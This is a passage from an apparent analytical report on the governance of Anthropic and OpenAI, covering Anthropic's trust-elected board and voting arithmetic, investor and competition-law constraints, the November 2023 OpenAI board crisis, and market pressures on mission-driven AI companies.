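| Directors serving | Ordinary majority | Votes needed if Razavi objected |
| --- | --- | --- |
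| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |

The 61% threshold looks deliberate. Three directors out of five are 60%, so if the trust had filled three of five seats, its directors would still have needed the vote of either Razavi or the common stockholders' director to make one of these decisions. On a board of seven, the trust's four directors would also have been one vote short.

How much this mattered depends on which decisions it covered, and those were listed in a private investors' rights agreement. The National Venture Capital Association's model agreement requires an investor director's approval for decisions such as hiring or firing executives, taking on large debts and changing the company's main business. If Anthropic's list was similar, Razavi and the founders together could have stopped the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive.

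Anthropic has since become more open about such agreements. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found an investors' rights agreement among the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October filing, though the current agreement may not show what an older one contained.

### What it could block just before the offering

The charter no longer contained the 61% rule when loops described it in October 2026. The only special power loops found in the charter itself concerned new shares. If Razavi did not approve certain kinds of stock issue, such as a new employee option plan, the preferred stockholders' anti-dilution protection would apply.

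Preferred stock converts into common stock at a set price. If the company issues new shares more cheaply, anti-dilution protection lowers that price, so each preferred share converts into more common stock. Suppose a company has 1 billion shares, its preferred stock converts at $10, and it grants 100 million options at $2 each. The options would bring in $200 million, which would have bought 20 million shares at the old price. The formula that most venture deals use gives a new conversion price of:

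$10 × (1,000 million + 20 million) ÷ (1,000 million + 100 million) = $9.27

Each preferred share would then convert into about 1.08 common shares instead of one. In a case like this, Razavi could not have stopped the option plan, but she could have made it more expensive for the common stockholders, including the founders. This protection is financial and has little direct effect on safety.

Razavi's ordinary vote may have mattered more during 2026. A director elected by the trust resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left six directors: three elected by the trust, the two founders and Razavi. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could cast a second vote to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided the outcome if the founders and Razavi had opposed the trust's three directors. The founders would have lost four to two if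 Razavi had voted with the trust's directors instead.

There is no public evidence that the board ever split this way. But while one of the trust's seats was vacant, an investor director could help defeat all of the trust's directors, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority. The trust could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat.

### What the public offering changed

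Anthropic's preferred stockholders lost their separate right to choose a director when the company went public in November 2026. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust still elects four of the seven directors, and a general stockholder vote elects the other three. The founders' company has 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can fill all three seats if they agree. If most of them can't agree, the company's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

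Razavi was still on the board after the listing, according to *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi*, a Romanian profile from November 21 (Ciobanu, 2026). She is still an investor director because she works for Spark, but Spark and the other former preferred stockholders can no longer keep her on the board. The founders have enough votes to elect someone else to her seat.

This makes Razavi less useful as a check on the founders, because it is harder to object to people who decide whether you keep your job. The trust's four directors can still overrule the founders, so the change is probably only a small loss for the mission. Still, whether Razavi counts as an independent voice depends partly on who has the power to replace her.

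Nasdaq's rules on independent directors don't fill the gap, because Anthropic qualifies for the exemption for controlled companies.

Razavi may not stay on the board for long. Venture funds usually sell their shares or distribute them to their own investors within a few years of a company going public, and their partners often leave the board around the same time. If she leaves, no investor has a contractual right to her seat under the voting arrangements Zinner describes.

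### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner. These figures exclude extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a value of roughly $1.4 trillion at the offer price of $83 per share. At that value, Amazon's stake was worth about $205 billion and Google's about $190 billion.

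Neither company's investment gives it a vote on directors. Both hold Anthropic's Class N stock, which is almost the opposite of OpenAI's Class N stock. Anthropic's has the same financial rights as the public's shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. Delaware law, for example, generally lets a class of stock vote on a change to the certificate of incorporation that would harm that class in particular.

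Court disclosures from early 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting control, board seat or board observer, according to *Anthropic S-1 cap table*, a guide by Allocations, which sells investment software. Amazon said in 2024 that it would not have a board seat either. The arrangement has therefore lasted through several rounds of investment.

Rijo reports that Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12%, which seems to conflict with the 14.6% in the prospectus. The cap may cover only some of Amazon's shares, because part of its stake came from notes that converted into stock at the offering.

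Anthropic also sold $26 billion of the same non-voting stock privately alongside the offering. The buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Zinner counts five of the seven as suppliers of chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Microsoft and Nvidia also own stock in OpenAI, so it would be awkward for either of them to attend board meetings at OpenAI or Anthropic.

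Shares that Amazon or Google sells to an unaffiliated buyer generally convert into voting stock. This conversion would not let the buyers take over the board, because the founders would still have a majority of the general vote.

### Competition law and shared directors

Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and compete with it, since they develop their own AI models. Competition law makes it risky for an investor to take a seat on a competitor's board.

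The main American rule is section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law. It bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. In 2025 it applied if each corporation had more than about $51 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits. It exempts small amounts of competition, such as when the competing sales are less than 2% of either company's total sales. Nobody has to prove that the shared director did any harm. The usual remedy is for the director to leave one of the boards.

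Eric Schmidt left Apple's board in 2009. He was running Google, which had started to compete with Apple in phones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was examining the overlap.

American authorities also apply section 8 to a company that sends two different people to two competing boards, because each may be acting as the company's deputy. On this view, Amazon could not avoid section 8 by putting one employee on OpenAI's board and another on Anthropic's. A venture fund with partners on the boards of two AI developers could also fall under section 8.

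SpaceX may also have a conflict under Section 8 of the Clayton Act. A Google executive, Donald Harrison, joined its board after Google invested in 2015. SpaceX began competing with Google in AI models when it bought xAI in February 2026. Section 8 gives a director up to a year to leave if a change in a company's business creates the conflict. If the section applies, a Google officer on SpaceX's board would have until February 2027 to leave.

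### Whether observers count

Section 8 of the Clayton Act mentions directors and officers but not observers. Musk still used it in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, citing Reid Hoffman's service on both companies' boards and Dee Templeton's role as Microsoft's observer on OpenAI's board.

In January 2025, the FTC and the Department of Justice filed a statement in the case. They argued that companies should not be able to avoid section 8 by using an observer instead of a director, because an observer can hear the same sensitive information. They also argued that a claim does not automatically end when the person leaves the board. The agencies took no position on whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken the law, and their view does not bind a court. In March 2025, the judge denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction.

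The agencies' argument makes sense if the danger is that rivals will learn each other's prices and plans. It fits the wording of the statute less well, since Congress could have extended the law to observers but did not. Even so, a company may decide that an observer isn't worth the trouble even if it might win in court. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report in July 2024, the same month it gave up its observer seat.

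Later in January 2025, the FTC's staff published a broader report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained various rights to be consulted, to share revenue and to receive sensitive technical and business information. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, and harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled staff. The report did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

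Merger law gives large investors another reason to prefer non-voting stock. American companies generally have to notify the authorities before buying a large amount of another company's voting stock, but not before buying non-voting stock.

### The British decisions

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can examine a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which is a lower standard than control. The CMA may look for such influence when an investor has 15% or more of the votes, and sometimes when it has less. It also considers whether the investor has a board seat. It reviewed four partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation.

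| Partnership | Decision | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | The companies did not meet the thresholds for UK sales or market share |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved to control |

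Not having a board seat probably helped Google, since a seat would have been evidence of influence. Amazon's case is less informative, because the CMA could dismiss it on grounds of size without deciding how much influence Amazon had.

The CMA accepted that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI, but took no action because that influence had not grown into control. Merger reviews reveal little about a company's mission, and this one did not cover whether Microsoft was pressing OpenAI to release models too early.

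Competition law can work against a developer's mission. Section 8 could bar an AI safety expert from sitting on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic, just as it could bar an executive who hoped to fix prices, even though the expert might notice a danger at one company that the other had missed. Yet it would let a venture fund with no stake in a competing business fill most of a developer's board, even if the fund had to sell its stake within a year and wanted every model released as soon as possible. The section also does not affect the nine directors whom OpenAI's two boards share, because the Foundation and OpenAI Group are not competitors.

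## Investor influence without a board seat

OpenAI had no investor directors in November 2023, when its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. The board agreed to take him back within five days. During that time, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to the whole staff and helped choose the people who replaced most of the directors. A rule against investor directors did not keep investors from influencing the board, though it is less clear how much they contributed to the reversal.

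### Five days in November 2023

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He waited until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the request of the independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley), he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear".

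On Friday, November 17, the four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman and told him at noon. They had given Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, less than a day's notice that she would be interim chief executive. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned as president that day.

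On Saturday, November 18, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. That weekend OpenAI's directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised.

On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman.

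On Monday, November 20, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to Fan and Nguyen. The employees called on the board to reinstate Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and then resign. Sutskever also signed the letter.

On Tuesday, November 21, Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed possible directors by text message. Late that night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

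### What made the board give way

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was probably the most powerful source of influence. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that hiring them would have cost Microsoft roughly $25 billion, including the value of shares they had not yet fully earned. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports a figure of up to $29 billion from Nadella's trial testimony. Even the lower figure is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

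Microsoft had offered OpenAI's employees the same work, with the same colleagues and the computing power to do it. Toner testified in 2026 that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the mission. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) also quotes her as saying that Microsoft's involvement made the threats to leave more credible. A board can dismiss such threats if employees have nowhere to go together.

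Microsoft did not create the employees' threat to resign, however. Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman that they would resign. Other companies also wanted to hire them. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI.

A pending share sale gave employees another reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital and possibly other investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, up from its previous valuation of $29 billion. Shares worth $1 million in the planned sale would have been worth about $340,000 at the old price, if anyone was still willing to buy them. The sale was due to close in early December, but Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged it "as good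 as dead" without Altman. She also reported hearing that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

Some employees may have signed for reasons other than money. Many admired Altman or were angry at the board, and Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own equity. But an employee with no opinion about Altman still had a strong financial reason to sign.

Reuters reported on November 20 that some investors were also exploring legal action against the directors. Their case looked weak because investors generally can't enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors. But the threat of even a weak lawsuit can frighten directors, who might spend years defending themselves. In December, Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that a lawyer for OpenAI had warned the directors they could be in breach of their duties if the company fell apart.

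Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture investor and former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, he testified at trial that he objected because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that OpenAI's board could have ignored him. One of the people he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in 2024.

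None of the usual tests of independence covers who suggested a director. Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann, though that does not make her loyal to Microsoft. Taylor testified correctly that the outgoing board had appointed its successors, but it did so while most of the staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft.

### Did the board simply handle it badly?

Nadella blamed the board's incompetence. He testified that he could not get a clear explanation for the dismissal, and called the affair "amateur city". On this view, investors had so much influence only because the directors gave employees no reason to support the board.

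Sutskever's deposition is the best evidence for this. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". Much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He also badly misjudged the employees, whose shares had tripled in value under Altman. He had not expected them to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

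A review by the law firm WilmerHale supports part of this criticism. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but has not published the full report. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor and Summers, who were appointed as part of the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the review.

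The former directors' testimony partly explains the poor process. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley said she had believed that OpenAI's structure could "resist pressure from investors", but that it depended on managers keeping the board informed. She and Toner had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media. Directors who did not trust the chief executive and had no staff of their own could not easily investigate him without his finding out.

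Still, before acting, the directors could have prepared a fuller explanation for the staff, hired an outside law firm to check the memo, or lined up a permanent successor. Any of these might have reduced the number of signatures.

Both explanations seem partly right. The board's poor explanation helps account for why almost all the staff turned against it. Microsoft's offer better explains why the directors could not wait for the staff to calm down, and why Microsoft had a say in who replaced them. Toner had lost her seat and Nadella was defending Microsoft in a lawsuit, so both witnesses also had reasons to favor their own versions.

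Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that letting self-appointed guardians of a mission override investors is dangerous. Gioino (2026) describes their main precedent in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew an Israeli licensee's contract. After boycotts and investor protests, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

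Fried sees the same result at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors most concerned about safety left. The outcomes are comparable, but if a board loses because investors and employees can make its decision too damaging to carry out, removing its powers is only one possible response. Another is to give it its own staff, lawyers and money before it needs them.

### Pressure in ordinary times

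Microsoft influenced OpenAI even when there was no crisis. In February 2021, while the companies were negotiating a new investment, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Murati testified that in 2022 the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that OpenAI had to reach that target to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion.

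In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT. Nadella replied that "sooner is best", and the subscription launched on February 1. This was a reasonable business decision and not obviously bad for safety. But an investor with no board seat was advising the chief executive on a product schedule, at a company whose directors had not known about ChatGPT's launch.

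Microsoft also had formal rights. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital. These decisions included changes to the structure, payouts to partners, and a merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital, so it effectively had a veto. If these terms still applied in November 2023, Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger between Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial business.

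A Microsoft executive testified that the veto also covered the business's 2025 conversion to a public benefit corporation. In the same deposition, he said Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board. Both statements can be true because an investor can hold a veto without having a vote on the board, so a list of directors is a poor guide to an investor's power.

### Money that depended on restructuring

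OpenAI's later investors tied their money to a deadline for replacing its capped-profit structure. The table lists the terms disclosed by SoftBank and reported in the press.

| Funding round | Amount | Valuation including the new money | Deadline | Consequence of missing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | October 2026 | The investment could become debt |
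| March 2025, led by SoftBank | $40 billion | $300 billion | December 31, 2025 | The round could shrink to $20 billion |

If OpenAI had missed both deadlines, it could have lost $20 billion of new money and owed investors $6.6 billion. Investors did not need a director on the board to make this risk clear. Even directors who cared only about the mission had to consider whether OpenAI could pursue it with so much less money.

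Microsoft could use its veto to bargain because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure before SoftBank's deadline. The two companies signed a preliminary agreement on September 11, 2025, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, about nine weeks before the deadline. Besides its uncapped stake, Microsoft got OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI got more freedom to raise capital from others, which its 2019 deal with Microsoft had restricted.

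David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert whom Elon Musk's lawyers hired for his suit against OpenAI, questioned whether the nonprofit had received enough for what it gave up in 2025 and in a 2023 deal with Microsoft. Under the 2023 terms, investors and the nonprofit were to receive a total of about $275 billion before any remaining profits went to the nonprofit. Microsoft's share was $92 billion and the nonprofit's was about $6 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit's stake had since become worth $200 billion. That is a good outcome for a charity, but it does not show that the nonprofit got a fair price.

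The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI, and SoftBank still provided its full investment in December 2025, so the deadlines did not force OpenAI to give investors everything its first plan had offered. The funding terms made it hard for OpenAI to refuse to restructure, but left a good deal of room to negotiate the form the restructuring would take.

### Dependence on computing power

OpenAI trains and runs its models on huge numbers of specialized chips, most of which other companies own. Altman once told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to Microsoft's servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed". Much of Microsoft's early investment reportedly took the form of credits for its cloud services, so OpenAI could have lost both funding and computing power in a dispute with its main investor.

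Microsoft was unlikely to carry out such a threat, because its own products used OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's financial commitments to Microsoft can influence its board even if Microsoft applies no pressure. If OpenAI spread its $250 billion of purchases from Microsoft evenly over ten years, it would owe $6.25 billion every three months, whether or not it had a new model to sell. A board considering delaying a model's release by three months would have to find the money for that payment elsewhere.

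OpenAI has since reduced its dependence on Microsoft. In 2026 the companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud provider. But two of OpenAI's newer investors, Amazon and Nvidia, also sell computing power or chips. Using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to threaten OpenAI, but it doesn't reduce OpenAI's total computing bill.

People disagree about whether the mission requires so much computing power. Sutskever testified that after an OpenAI system beat a top video game player in 2017, the founders realized that they would "need a big computer" to make further progress (Piedmont Exedra). Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that computing power was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever seems right if the mission requires OpenAI to build the most advanced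 models, but if OpenAI could fulfill it by doing safety research on smaller models, much of its dependence on investors is a choice.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic filed confidentially on June 1, 2026, and was listed by November. AP (2026) reported on June 9 that OpenAI had also filed, but by early December OpenAI had not announced a date for its offering.

Public stockholders would have little direct power over OpenAI Group's board while the Foundation kept its Class N stock, but they could sell their shares. Selling can lower the share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay employees in stock. Investors would reprice the shares within minutes of hearing about a safety delay.

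A listing could make employees either less or more likely to revolt against the board. In 2023, they faced losing a rare chance to sell their shares. Employees of a listed company can sell regularly once any initial restrictions end, so they have less reason to revolt over one canceled sale. But they can also see every day what the board's decisions are costing them. If the share price fell 10% after the board delayed a model, an employee with $2 million in stock would lose $200,000 on paper that day.

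Disclosure is the clearest benefit for the mission. A listed American company must generally report the departure of a director or chief executive within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director sends about it. It must also report most deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. These rules would cover OpenAI Group but not the Foundation, although nine people sit on both boards.

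Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety practices. This gives managers a reason to describe those practices accurately, and perhaps to promise less. Securities law protects people who lose money on the shares, so it would do little about a danger that OpenAI Group had described honestly.

A company may also weaken its mission protections to attract buyers before it lists. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that Anthropic's PBC status could lead some investors to pay less. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI could not get a reasonable valuation because of its structure, it might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreements. This argument is harder for OpenAI to make because Anthropic completed a record offering while a trust chose most of its board.

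### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to give up their social commitments under market pressure. In their original argument, a bidder offers to buy a public company and plans to make it more profitable by abandoning its principles. Each small stockholder may dislike the plan but knows that their own shares will not decide the outcome, so nearly everyone sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and abandon the principles first.

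That version does not fit OpenAI Group or Anthropic well, because a bidder could not take over either board just by buying shares on the market. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, adapts the argument to AI developers. It claims that these companies protected themselves against stockholders but not against "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own part of the company and also provide something it can't do without. An ordinary stockholder who dislikes a decision can only sell or complain, but OpenAI's researchers can leave and its suppliers can withhold computing power.

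According to the chapter, a startup can't afford to pay scarce researchers and chip owners entirely in cash, so it pays them partly in shares, which means they benefit from riskier and more profitable decisions. AI researchers have little to fear if a risk goes badly for the company, because they can easily find another job. So the people the company most needs to keep have a reason to oppose expensive caution, whoever sits on the board.

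The events of November 2023 fit this argument well, as does what happened to OpenAI's safety staff. Campbell left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of advanced AI. When people like her leave, those who remain are more likely to favor commercial work, and the next board that wants to slow down will have fewer allies. According to Gioino, the companies that Sutskever and Murati later founded gave no separate body the power to protect a mission. If founders can raise billions without such a body, market pressure may also be discouraging companies from creating one.

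The chapter considers two ways to change these incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals, but somebody would have to measure safety, and shares that employees earn over three years can't reflect dangers that appear ten years later. It could also pay suppliers with cash raised from cheap debt that turns into stock if the company abandons its mission. Abandoning the mission would then cost existing stockholders money. But an AI developer needs tens of billions of dollars, so it would be hard to find people willing to lend on those terms.

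OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is harder to reconcile with the argument that markets always wear down a mission structure. OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and investors, employees and Microsoft all had money at stake. The plan failed because two attorneys general had legal authority that investors could not buy or overcome by threatening to invest elsewhere, and the investors still provided their money afterward.

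Older companies provide some precedent for nonprofit control. Many Danish foundations have controlled successful businesses for decades, though few of those businesses have needed as much outside capital as an AI developer. Competition for talent can also help a company's mission as well as harm it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so a company that wants to hire people like them has a reason to keep its promises.

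Drift seems to be a strong pressure that a company can resist, but probably not with a well-designed board alone. Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied the idea to AI companies, reached a similar view after Altman's return. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him as concluding that good governance can help for a time but "cannot be a long-term substitute" for government regulation of catastrophic risks. The restructuring supports him in one respect, because public officials did what OpenAI's own board had not.

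### What a seat would add

A seat on OpenAI's board would probably have made little difference to Microsoft in November 2023. If a Microsoft executive had been a seventh director, the four directors who dismissed Altman would still have had a majority. They hid their plans from Altman and Brockman, and would surely have hidden them from Microsoft's director too.

A seat on OpenAI's board might have restrained Microsoft. Nadella owed loyalty to Microsoft's stockholders, so he could try to hire OpenAI's entire staff. A Microsoft executive on the nonprofit's board would have owed loyalty to its mission, and could have faced a lawsuit for helping to prepare the offer to hire them. Microsoft could have kept its director out of the matter, but then the seat would have been no use to it during the crisis.

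A board seat is more useful to an investor in ordinary times. Altman's texts and, for a few months in 2024, a board observer gave Microsoft some of the early information a director would get. But Altman chose what to share in his texts, and neither the texts nor the observer gave Microsoft a vote.

Investors' other means of influence are also expensive or slow. Microsoft would have had to spend about $25 billion to carry out its 2023 offer, and SoftBank could set conditions only when OpenAI needed new money. A director representing an investor could argue for an earlier release at every board meeting, at almost no cost to the investor.

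## Directors chosen by a trust without a financial stake

An investor's director risks almost nothing by pressing for an early release, but this matters less if most of the other directors were chosen by people who do not profit from it. Anthropic has tried to arrange this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares in the company and do not sit on its board, but they elect four of its seven directors. The founders Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor director Yasmin Razavi hold the other three seats.

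Outsiders knew little about the trust's terms until recently. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and reported that its rules were undisclosed. Four days later, on October 26, Anthropic published its stock market filing, which clarified much about the trust, but commentators still give different accounts of who can overrule it.

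### Who elects the seven directors

The trust votes through a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share "generally" lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The share carries no vote on other stockholder business, and Lichtenberg notes that it has no expiration date.

The offering closed on November 20, 2026, and changed who elects the other three directors.

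| Seats | Directors in October 2026 | Who elected them before the offering | Who elects them now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The trust | The trust |
| Two | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | Voting stockholders generally; the founders' company has 50.1% of the vote |
| One | Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders | The same general vote |

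Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell is a former White House official, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis.

The cover pages of the first filing and the third amendment, dated November 17, describe the trust in almost the same words, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have traded away the trust's main powers while it was marketing its shares.

### What the founders' share can do

The founders' company holds one share of Class F stock, which Anthropic planned to issue immediately before the offering closed. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time. The Class F share's vote decides the elections for three board seats and most other questions that go to stockholders. The public's Class A shares can never outvote it, however many Anthropic issues.

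A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes. While all seven remain, four of them can choose three directors. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have been left at the company for 90 days. If three were left, two could control 50.1% of the vote.

Lichtenberg reports that a founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their stock. Each founder had about 240 million shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of this. Keeping the pledge would leave each with about $4 billion and the same say over the company. That seems better for the mission than the usual arrangement, in which founders' fortunes grow with the share price, but $4 billion is still a strong reason to care about profits. The founders may also keep control of the votes attached to some donated shares. Rijo found two irrevocable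 agreements that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms once the Class F share is gone. The staggered terms would slow anyone trying to win seats by buying stock. Public stockholders would decide the general vote, but the trust would still elect a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point.

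Until then, the founders have more influence than their seats alone give them. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is the president and chairs the board. She also sits on the nominating committee, which Nasdaq rules would normally reserve for independent directors. Anthropic is exempt from that requirement because the trust, which is meant as a safeguard against insiders, controls most of the board seats.

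### The arithmetic of a contested vote

The trust had a one-vote majority until May 2026, when Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned. loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by October 7.

The table shows what would happen if the founders and Razavi voted together against the trust's directors. It uses the rules in force before the offering, when the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

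| Situation | Trust's directors | Founders and Razavi | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors win |
| All seats filled, but one of the trust's directors joins the founders | 3 | 4 | The founders win |
| Kreps's seat empty, ordinary business | 3 | 3 | Dario Amodei breaks the tie |
| Kreps's seat empty, a motion to dismiss Dario Amodei, and he votes | 3 | 3 | The motion fails |
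| The same motion, but he leaves the meeting | 3 | 2 | The motion passes |

Dario Amodei presumably could not use his tie-break in a vote on his own dismissal, but he would not need it, because a tied motion fails. So for at least four months, the trust's directors could not have replaced him as chief executive unless he recused himself or one of the other directors voted with them.

The vacancy also affected who could hold a meeting. Under Delaware's default rule, a seven-seat board needs four directors present to meet, even if one seat is empty. Four trust directors could have met and made decisions without the others. The remaining three could not, though they could still prevent the others from meeting by staying away.

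A full board doesn't remove the second problem in the table, which is that one persuaded director is enough to defeat the other three. The trust can remove a director it thinks management has captured, but it has to notice first. The founders meet the trust's directors at every board meeting and can try to persuade them there.

Anthropic needed a new charter to create the Class F share, and the new charter may have changed the tie-break.

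### How trustees get and lose their places

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard.

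One-year terms let the trustees easily drop a colleague who does the job badly, but they do little to help if the whole group has become complacent, because the trustees themselves decide whom to reappoint.

When Bernanke joined the trust in July, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of this job affected anything he did as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a financial interest in good relations with its managers. Barring trustees from joining the company for two years after they leave the trust would address this interest,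 which a rule against owning shares does not.

The charter in force in October 2026 also implied that the trust was party to a voting agreement with others, which was private at the time. loops points out that such an agreement could oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it did, the trust would have less freedom than its right to elect four directors suggests.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is fair, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, even though Anthropic's filing lists that field first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. An economist or a national security expert could be very useful on how AI will affect jobs or wars, but would have more trouble judging whether a safety test was good enough and would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own staff for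 that.

### Advance notice and advice

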